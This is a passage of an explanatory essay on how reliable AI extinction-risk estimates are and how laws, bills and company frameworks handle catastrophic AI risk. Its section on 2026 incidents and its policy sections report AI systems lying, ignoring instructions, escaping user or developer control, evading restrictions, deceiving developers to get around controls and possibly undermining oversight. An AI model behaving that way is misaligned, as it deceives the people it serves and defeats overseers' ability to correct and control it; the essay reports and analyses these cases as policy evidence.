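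### Too high or too low?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause.

They also argue that the scoring rule inflates forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a wide range in mind should report a number towards the top of it. This part of the argument is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The report with the best expected score is the average, 5.05%. An expected-value calculation needs that same average, even though it may look inflated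 to someone who thinks of 1% as the middle of the range.

Modesty can also inflate an estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The best scientific figure is about one in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

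There is also evidence of error in the other direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in 2022 gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four tests, and experts gave it 24.6%. In July 2025, AI passed one of those tests by reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Fast progress doesn't necessarily mean great danger, but anyone whose low p(doom) depended on slow progress should have raised that estimate.

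*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that experts' small probabilities are too big. It analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, so their low probabilities were much too low. Most of the questions were about current affairs, and few were about anything as rare as a catastrophe, so the finding doesn't show how to correct a p(doom).

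Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low. They say the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That might be a fair rule for a legislature, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether 10% is an overestimate.

Agreement between forecasters doesn't make their estimates much more reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question that AI researchers had answered in a survey. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100%. But the models learned from much of the same writing, including many published guesses about this question. If any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 answers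 is about as informative as averaging two independent ones. The same problem affects people who work together and read each other's estimates.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Defenders of forecasting answer that people have to make judgements about unprecedented events anyway, and that numbers make those judgements clearer. For example, before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the chance of an invasion before 2023. Their estimate rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to about 70% by 11 February, when some commentators were still insisting that Russia would not invade.

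This is a good argument for forecasting wars, which have many precedents, but it is less convincing for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. They would like more forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and military spending, because people can later check whether those were right.

People can also use numbers to find out what they disagree about. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They agree to reconsider if an AI-enabled cyberattack cuts off a country's electricity for a day. After such an attack, the first might raise his estimate to one in 1,000, while the second barely changes hers because she had expected something like it. Both learn more from comparing these responses than from arguing over their original estimates.

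Narayanan and Kapoor complain that policymakers turn the numbers back into vague feelings. Their example is Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. That is a fair criticism of Khan, but it implies that an optimist's p(doom) should be about 0.015%, and the point would have been hard to make as clearly without numbers.

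A reader of the essay made a more damaging reply, pointing out that uncertainty also counts against the essay's own recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably *increase* existential risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they know this. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to do good if the risk is high.

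Narayanan and Kapoor give strong reasons to distrust a figure of 10%, but the reader is right that those reasons apply equally to a figure of one in 10,000. They promised a later essay on why restrictions would backfire. They may have a good case, but it can't be based on the unreliability of forecasts.

Another reader argued that it is unclear what a baseline p(doom) assumes about safety work, a problem that most defenders of forecasting overlook. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody does anything. But AI poses no risk unless people build it, and the companies that build it also try to make it controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by comparing two described futures, as the biosecurity experts did when they estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards on AI models.

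### How far to discount a weak estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, proposed a middle course between ignoring a poorly supported number and taking it at face value. He points out that most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over an average of five stars from three. A beer-rating site he cites accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to every beer, each giving the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

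Karnofsky wants donors to treat claims about charities in the same way. They should start with a prior, a view of how much good such actions usually do, and move towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. He asked Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, to work out the math. Suppose the average value of an action is 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates one action's value at *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*. If the values and errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is *X*/(1 + *s*²).

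| Claimed value | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

In the last two rows, the claim's error is as large as the claim itself. The adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1), which falls as the claim grows, so the mugger makes his offer less attractive each time he raises it. As Toby Ord pointed out in the comments, this adjustment is an attempt to calculate expected value properly rather than abandon it.

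Ord also objected that a bell curve is the wrong prior for the mugger. Under a bell curve, the chance that an action is at least ten standard deviations better than average is about one in 10^23. Anyone who starts with that prior has almost decided in advance that no action can be hugely important. If the value of actions has a fat tail, as deaths from epidemics do, claims of huge value should be discounted much less.

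The adjustment can also raise an estimate. Suppose a reader starts with a 1% risk of AI catastrophe and gives any new forecast a fifth of the weight, which is what Amodei's formula implies if the forecast's error is twice as wide as her uncertainty. A forecast of 10% moves her to 2.8%. A forecast of one in a million moves her to 0.8%, which is 8,000 times the forecast. People who use Karnofsky's argument against high estimates of AI risk should accept that it also applies to very low ones.

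Most of the disagreement is then about the prior. Someone's prior will be low if they compare AI with earlier technologies that people expected to end the world, and high if they compare it with the arrival of a more capable species. Karnofsky admits he usually can't justify a prior formally and relies on intuition, which isn't much better than the hunches Gold complains about.

In a comment on Lewis's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell, of the University of Miami, suggested that probabilities are Pascalian when they are tiny, more or less made up, and possibly wrong by many orders of magnitude. He thinks a small probability is fine if it isn't ridiculously tiny or if solid evidence supports it. If good astronomical models showed that a new asteroid survey had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would simply do the arithmetic.

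Another commenter suggested a practical reason for such a rule. People are bad at judging tiny probabilities that have no evidence behind them, so a habit of rejecting arguments based on such probabilities protects them from conmen.

Lewis agreed that it matters how well an estimate is supported, but he preferred to discount a poorly supported estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the discounted figure at face value. His approach seems better for policy because it doesn't require sorting numbers into well supported and poorly supported. An invented 10% is not Pascalian on either approach. It may be badly wrong, and a government may be right to discount it heavily, but the discounted risk could easily still be 1% or 0.1%.

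### Probability and confidence

A percentage doesn't show how well supported it is. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have studied the race closely and found it even, or may know nothing about it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability of a claim from an analyst's confidence that she has a sound basis for that probability. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate would change with further study.

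Two decisions by American presidents show why the difference matters. In 2007, intelligence analysts were virtually certain that Syria was building a reactor for a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the rest of the programme, so the head of the CIA reported low confidence. President George W. Bush decided not to attack, partly because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. The reactor was also years from producing weapons material, so there was time to learn more.

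In 2011 President Barack Obama had much weaker grounds for thinking that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, but the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. Obama ordered the raid that spring, when intelligence officials had run out of practical ways to learn more and the people in the compound might leave at any time.

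Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials respond to such distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, including a possible hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability and each of the three parts of confidence. All three parts affected how the officials judged the decisions.

In standard decision theory, a well-supported 10% and a poorly supported 10% should lead to the same choice if the choice has to be made now. But many people think a government needs solid evidence before it harms someone. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of argument about freedom, citing Friedman and Zeckhauser's work in support. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do badly on two of that work's three criteria, the evidence and the range of opinion.

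The remaining part is how much further study would help, and for AI the answer is mixed. Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's p(doom) in the tournament, but researchers can find out within months how often a particular safeguard fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly recommends that where nobody can estimate the final probability precisely, researchers ask which assumptions matter most and what evidence would change the assessment.

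Outside debates about AI catastrophe, the standard advice is to report confidence along with a probability. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), people who assess risks can give a range of probabilities and should describe the knowledge behind it and how strong that knowledge is. A p(doom) reported this way might be "between 0.1% and 20% this century, from judgement alone", which would mislead fewer people than "10%".

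### Ranking the evidence

The older fields suggest a rough order of evidence, from strongest to weakest:

| Kind of evidence | Example from another field | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | metre-sized asteroids hitting the atmosphere | counts of incidents, but no catastrophes |
| Physical models | the orbit of 2024 YR4 | nothing for loss of control |
| Component models | fault trees for reactors | failure rates for some safeguards, guesses for other steps |
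| Precursors | power cuts at reactors | many incidents, with unknown chances of escalation |
| Structured judgement | surveys about nuclear war | surveys and the 2022 tournament |
| Bare possibility | the mugger's threat | scenarios that nobody has ruled out |

The order isn't strict. A good physical model is better than a handful of past cases, and even a large set of frequencies is of little use far from the cases it covers. titotal illustrates this with a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Their death tolls follow a power law, and extending the curve to a death toll of the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The observed death tolls cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the curve bends slightly,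 the answer could easily be 1,000 times lower.

Most of the evidence for AI catastrophe belongs in the fifth row, with a growing amount in the third and fourth. This is still much stronger support than the mugger offers, which is only that his claim is logically possible.

### The incidents of 2026

The evidence from precursors grew quickly in 2026. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a count of more than 300 reported incidents in July in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. This was nearly double June's figure. The count comes from an observatory funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

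Other counts use different definitions. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of many kinds of harm from AI, added 148 entries from May to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents that Anthropic disclosed in reports on three of its models, three that OpenAI disclosed, and two that companies shared anonymously. It warns that much worse incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

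Before 2026, most evidence that AI systems might secretly pursue goals of their own came from evaluations, tests in which researchers put a model in an artificial situation and watch what it does. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out that behaviour seen in such tests may never occur in ordinary use, and they search public sources for cases where it did. Real incidents partly answer that doubt, because a sceptic can no longer say that AI systems deceive people or evade restrictions only when researchers set them up to.

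The counts don't show how fast the danger is growing. A doubling in one month could mean that the systems are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that more people are reporting problems. Nobody knows how many tasks the systems completed without incident, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the counts.

These incidents are even less informative about catastrophe. After 300 incidents with no catastrophe, it is unlikely that each had more than a 1% chance of causing one. That bound is too loose to be much use, because even a one-in-10,000 chance per incident would mean a 30% yearly risk if there were 3,600 incidents a year. It's also possible that none of the incidents could have led to anything worse than lost money or deleted files.

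The evidence of 2026 mainly concerns the early steps of Carlsmith's six. Companies are building capable systems that make plans, they have strong reasons to sell them, and they can't yet make them reliably obedient. None of the reported incidents came close to causing a trillion dollars of damage, let alone permanently disempowering humanity, so the probabilities of those later steps still rest on argument and judgement.

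Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that much of the missing evidence lies outside AI research. If AI kills everyone by helping someone design a virus, the risk depends partly on whether such a virus is possible and how well public health systems would respond. If AI dominates people instead, the risk depends on things like who controls the power supplies and computer parts it needs. Experts on those subjects could narrow the later probabilities in a way that another survey of AI researchers can't. Benthall also finds it odd that people campaign more about AI than about epidemics when they fear an AI-designed virus. This point is less persuasive, because a government can work on both, and AI may make such a virus easy to design.

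## What part do probabilities play in actual AI laws and company rules?

None of the main AI laws or leading bills in the US Congress sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Nobody has to prove that the risk is 10%, or any other figure, before these rules apply. Legislators have mostly based them on how much computing power a model took to train, how many people an accident could hurt and what procedures a company must follow. They address likelihood with words like "foreseeable" and "imminent".

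| Rule | Words that matter | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "high-impact capabilities" | capability, judged mainly by computing power |
| EU Code of Practice | risks the developer finds "acceptable" | a procedure |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | "foreseeable and material risk" | amount of harm, with no stated probability |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), safety checks | "probability and magnitude" | probability, with no number |
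| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | "present or impending" | urgency |
| Anthropic's draft bill | a foreseeable and imminent risk | urgency and amount of harm |

### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But its strictest duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, depend on capability. The act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The act doesn't state how small the remaining risk must be.

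The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025 to help developers comply, comes closer to a rule about probability. A developer that signs it agrees to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and hold back a model that doesn't meet those criteria. However, the estimate can be a word such as "unlikely". Developers must define risk levels by what a model can do, but adding probabilities is optional.

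California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

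California's law and the limit on industrial accidents set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive both use a threshold of 50 deaths. The British limit also specifies a frequency of one in 5,000 a year, while California's law describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material". A court would probably call a 1% chance of such an accident material, but it is hard to guess how it would treat a chance of one in 100,000.

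The vagueness matters less than it might because SB 53 doesn't ban models above any level of risk. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, in which they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company could therefore break the law by calling a risk negligible when its own tests suggested otherwise, even though no law specifies how much risk is too much.

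New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with a higher bar. It covered harms of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Mondaq, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. In everyday English a 10% chance isn't probable, so that wording could have excluded even the risk Hubinger describes. The amended act uses California's "foreseeable and material" instead, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

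### Benefits against risks

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest of any bill to requiring an expected-value calculation. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as still in committee in September. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator to check that, with their precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both.

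Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits. A 10% chance of a $1 billion cyberattack is an expected loss of $100 million, so on that risk alone the model passes a cost-benefit test. Now suppose it might also escape control and kill everyone. If we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. The model then fails the test if it adds more than about one in 160,000 to the probability of extinction. At $10 million a life, the limit is one in 1.6 million.

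So the bill implies a maximum probability without stating one, and that maximum depends on the model's benefits and the value of a life. An evaluator might be able to estimate the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, but no one has a way to tell whether a model's contribution to extinction risk is above or below one in 160,000. In practice, evaluators would probably look at what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, and use their judgement for the rest.

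### Stopping a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as California's, and "imminent" means "present or impending".

Longer restrictions require more evidence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, without first warning the developer if the danger was too urgent. That order would expire within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could extend it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. This seems a sensible way to act on weak evidence, because a mistaken order would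 be temporary.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would make it harder to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Before blocking a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

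Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. Judges would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the danger is the reason for the case. But it is strange to leave it out, because the danger would be a disputed probability, while the developer could document a fairly certain loss from blocking.

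Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement and rejects his comparison with workplace and chemical hazards, because a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft's restrictions on state laws and was open to reconsidering its risk threshold, which it had taken from California.

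Neither bill would let the government block today's models because of Hubinger's 10% estimate. His estimate covers the next decade, and he considers current models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026). He is worried about future AI that repeatedly improves itself. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 listed AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). Hashim says the leaked draft has provisions for automated AI research, but the danger from such research isn't among the draft's three grounds for blocking a model.

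An imminence requirement protects companies from orders based on speculation. It also prevents the government from acting until a dangerous model exists or is about to exist, which may leave little time. Asteroid planners can wait for better data because they usually know how many years they have.

### Why companies use capability thresholds

AI companies' own rules mostly depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, one threshold Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used is whether a model could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make weapons of mass destruction.

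Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, far more than the harm in California's definition. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the language of probability. Some of its thresholds concern whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for that harm.

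A company can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, for example by giving it laboratory problems to troubleshoot or a simulated network to attack, and comparing its results with those of human experts. But the probability of a catastrophe also depends on things that no test of the model measures, such as who gets hold of it, what they want, how well the rest of the world can defend itself and what rival models can do.

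But a capability threshold still depends on a judgment about probability. Somebody has to decide at what level of skill a model needs stronger safeguards, and their choice makes sense only if the danger becomes unacceptable around that level. The danger may still be low after a model passes the threshold, because the safeguards may work.

SB 53 gives these company rules some legal force in California by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company can still revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

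### What "low risk" means

Anthropic also publishes reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. In February 2026 it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic judged the risk from the models covered in its August 2026 risk report to be low.

A reader can't tell from "low" whether Anthropic means one in 100 or one in 100,000. If the catastrophe is the death of everyone now alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives at the first probability and 80,000 at the second. A range of probabilities, even a very wide one, would help outsiders judge whether they would accept the risk Anthropic calls low.

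Anthropic's reasoning matters more than the label, though. Anthropic argued partly that the models were unlikely to be able to undermine oversight secretly. A more capable model could weaken that argument even if it were no more inclined to misbehave. The Rundown AI says the reasoning will need to be tested again for more capable successors, and that outsiders should know which findings would trigger a slowdown and who checks them.

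### The case for explicit risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that companies also state how much risk is too much. For instance, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack larger than a given size by more than a given number of percentage points. Other dangerous industries already use limits like this.

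The main argument for setting limits on risk is that people care about capabilities because of the harm they could lead to, so it is more principled to start from the harm. A stated limit also lets a company compare different dangers on one scale and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. And if the company sets the limit before it has a finished model to sell, it will find it harder to persuade itself later that the model's risk is acceptable.

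The main argument against tying release decisions to risk estimates is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. If a release depends on a number that the company's own staff produce, they will be under pressure to produce a low one. Somebody also has to decide how many deaths are worth how much benefit, and a company isn't the obvious body to decide that for the public.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mostly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They also recommend that regulators explore setting the risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies. If risk estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly in release decisions.

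As a made-up example of how the conversion might work, suppose a company will accept at most a one-in-10,000 increase in the yearly chance of a major biological attack, and thinks 100 groups a year would try to use its model for one. To stay within that limit without safeguards, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most one in a million. If safeguards stop 99 of the 100 groups, it can raise the remaining group's chance by up to one in 10,000. The company then has to judge which test scores correspond to that much help.

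Every input here is uncertain, and the permitted increase falls by a factor of ten if 1,000 groups try instead of 100. But people can argue about the number of groups and measure how often the safeguards fail, which they can't do when a company says only that its model is below the threshold.

Companies rely on capability thresholds, the part of the proposal that they were already following, and none of the three companies' 2025 frameworks states a maximum probability of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to identify their "risk thresholds", but the bill describes these as thresholds for assessing whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", so they are capability thresholds rather than the kind of risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues want.

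### Numbers in politics

The best-known public warnings don't contain a probability either. The one-sentence 2023 Statement on AI Risk called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

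In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment. That month the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group argued that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

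Hubinger's 10% figure in September gave people a number they could repeat. It is hard to know how much the figure contributed to the political reaction, because Coxon's post spread so widely and people were already angry about data centres. Lichtenberg also mentions the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how a claim can seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones.

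The proposals that followed don't use the 10% figure. Ted Cruz said he was working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", Semafor reports. Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a closed-door session with Hinton and other researchers, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In Britain, a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. So the figure may have helped get politicians' attention, but they still had to find another basis for the rules.

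### What a numerical limit would need

Asteroid planners can tie a formal warning to a 1% chance of impact because three centres use the same observations and get nearly the same answer. If a law blocked AI models with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, one evaluator might estimate 0.1% and another 10%, and the developer would have an incentive to hire the first. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, already expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" under Anthropic's draft, which doesn't require evaluators to be licensed. The FRONTIER Act's licensing would reduce this problem, but licensed evaluators could still reach different estimates.

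Nuclear regulation is a more realistic precedent, because the NRC's numerical safety goals are aims rather than licensing requirements. AI regulators could likewise publish a goal for the risk of catastrophe long before anyone could prove that a model met it, and use the goal to decide how strict capability thresholds should be.

They would also need records of near misses like the ones the NRC collects. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control, which would capture many more near misses. California is due to begin publishing yearly summaries of its incident reports in 2027.

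## Which decision rules justify precaution without letting tiny chances dominate?

A government that can't set a numerical limit on catastrophic risk still has to decide whether a particular law is worth having. Suppose the United States is considering a licensing law for the most powerful AI models. Over ten years it would cost Americans $100 billion, mostly because useful products would arrive later. It would also lower the chance that AI kills everyone in that decade, but nobody knows by how much. Some decision rules depend heavily on the size of that reduction, and others hardly use it.

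### Counting only people alive now

Cost-benefit analysis compares the law's cost with the money value of the harm it is expected to prevent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, a figure they get from how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of death. With 330 million Americans, preventing an otherwise certain extinction would be worth $3,300 trillion. The law is worth that amount multiplied by how much it reduces the probability of extinction.

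| Cut in the chance of extinction | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $3.3 trillion | +$3.2 trillion |
| one in a million | $3.3 billion | −$96.7 billion |
| one in a billion | $3.3 million | almost −$100 billion |

The law passes only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about one in 33,000. Counting all eight billion people alive at the same value moves the break-even point to one in 800,000. The number of living people limits the stakes, so the break-even point can't move much further, and a mugger can't make up for a tiny probability by claiming higher stakes.

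Counting future people removes that limit. If ten quadrillion people could live in the future, as in Balfour's story about the pint, the law is worth $100 billion even if it cuts the risk by only one in a trillion. With Bostrom's 10^52 future lives, a cut of one in 10^48 is enough.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this kind of argument "overshoots". It supports spending more on preventing catastrophes, but it also supports extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept, for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue that governments should spend much more even if future generations don't matter.

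Their example is a package of American precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They think it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, and about $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

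The money values are deliberately cautious. The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of possible versions of our world and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about one in 1,600, so if it prevented a catastrophe in only one in 10,000, its costs would exceed its benefits.

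AI safety and governance also make up only a minority of the package, at most $10 billion. Most of the rest would go on pandemics, where there is better evidence. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, without any need to estimate the chance of extinction.

Shulman and Thornley count future generations only as much as today's citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. This seems a good compromise for a democracy, because larger estimates of the future population don't increase the budget.

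### How much to spend on AI risk

The best-known estimate for AI alone comes from the economist Charles Jones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US GDP per person.

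How much to spend also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main scenario, there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $4.4 trillion a year in the United States, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

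Jones ignores future generations in this scenario, and the answer is very sensitive to the probability. Roughly speaking, the first dollar is worth spending only if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5)
- the number of years of spending (10)
- the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP (0.6)

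The product is 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the third number would be 0.06 and the product 0.3, so the recommended budget would fall from $4.4 trillion a year to zero. Pascal's wager differs because no cut in the probability changes its conclusion.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the runs justified spending 8.1% of GDP a year. About 65% justified spending at least 1%, and 33% justified spending nothing. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, and shouldn't be read as a 65% chance that large spending is right. No one has data on how much safety a year's GDP would buy, or knows how to spend trillions of dollars on AI safety.

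Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about invented probabilities applies fully to cost-benefit analysis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that if billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk implies drastic policies, such as raising spending by orders of magnitude or stopping AI development. That is why they don't want governments to base the calculation on a guess. The objection is serious, but it concerns the estimate used in the analysis. A bad estimate can lead cost-benefit analysis to recommend a huge mistake without making the method Pascalian.

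### How much risk the benefits are worth

A stricter law might ban the most powerful models altogether, and the government would then have to weigh the risk against the benefits that AI could have brought. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on risk aversion, which in these economic models measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If risk aversion is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2, going from $50,000 to $100,000 a year adds only half as much as going from $25,000 to $50,000.

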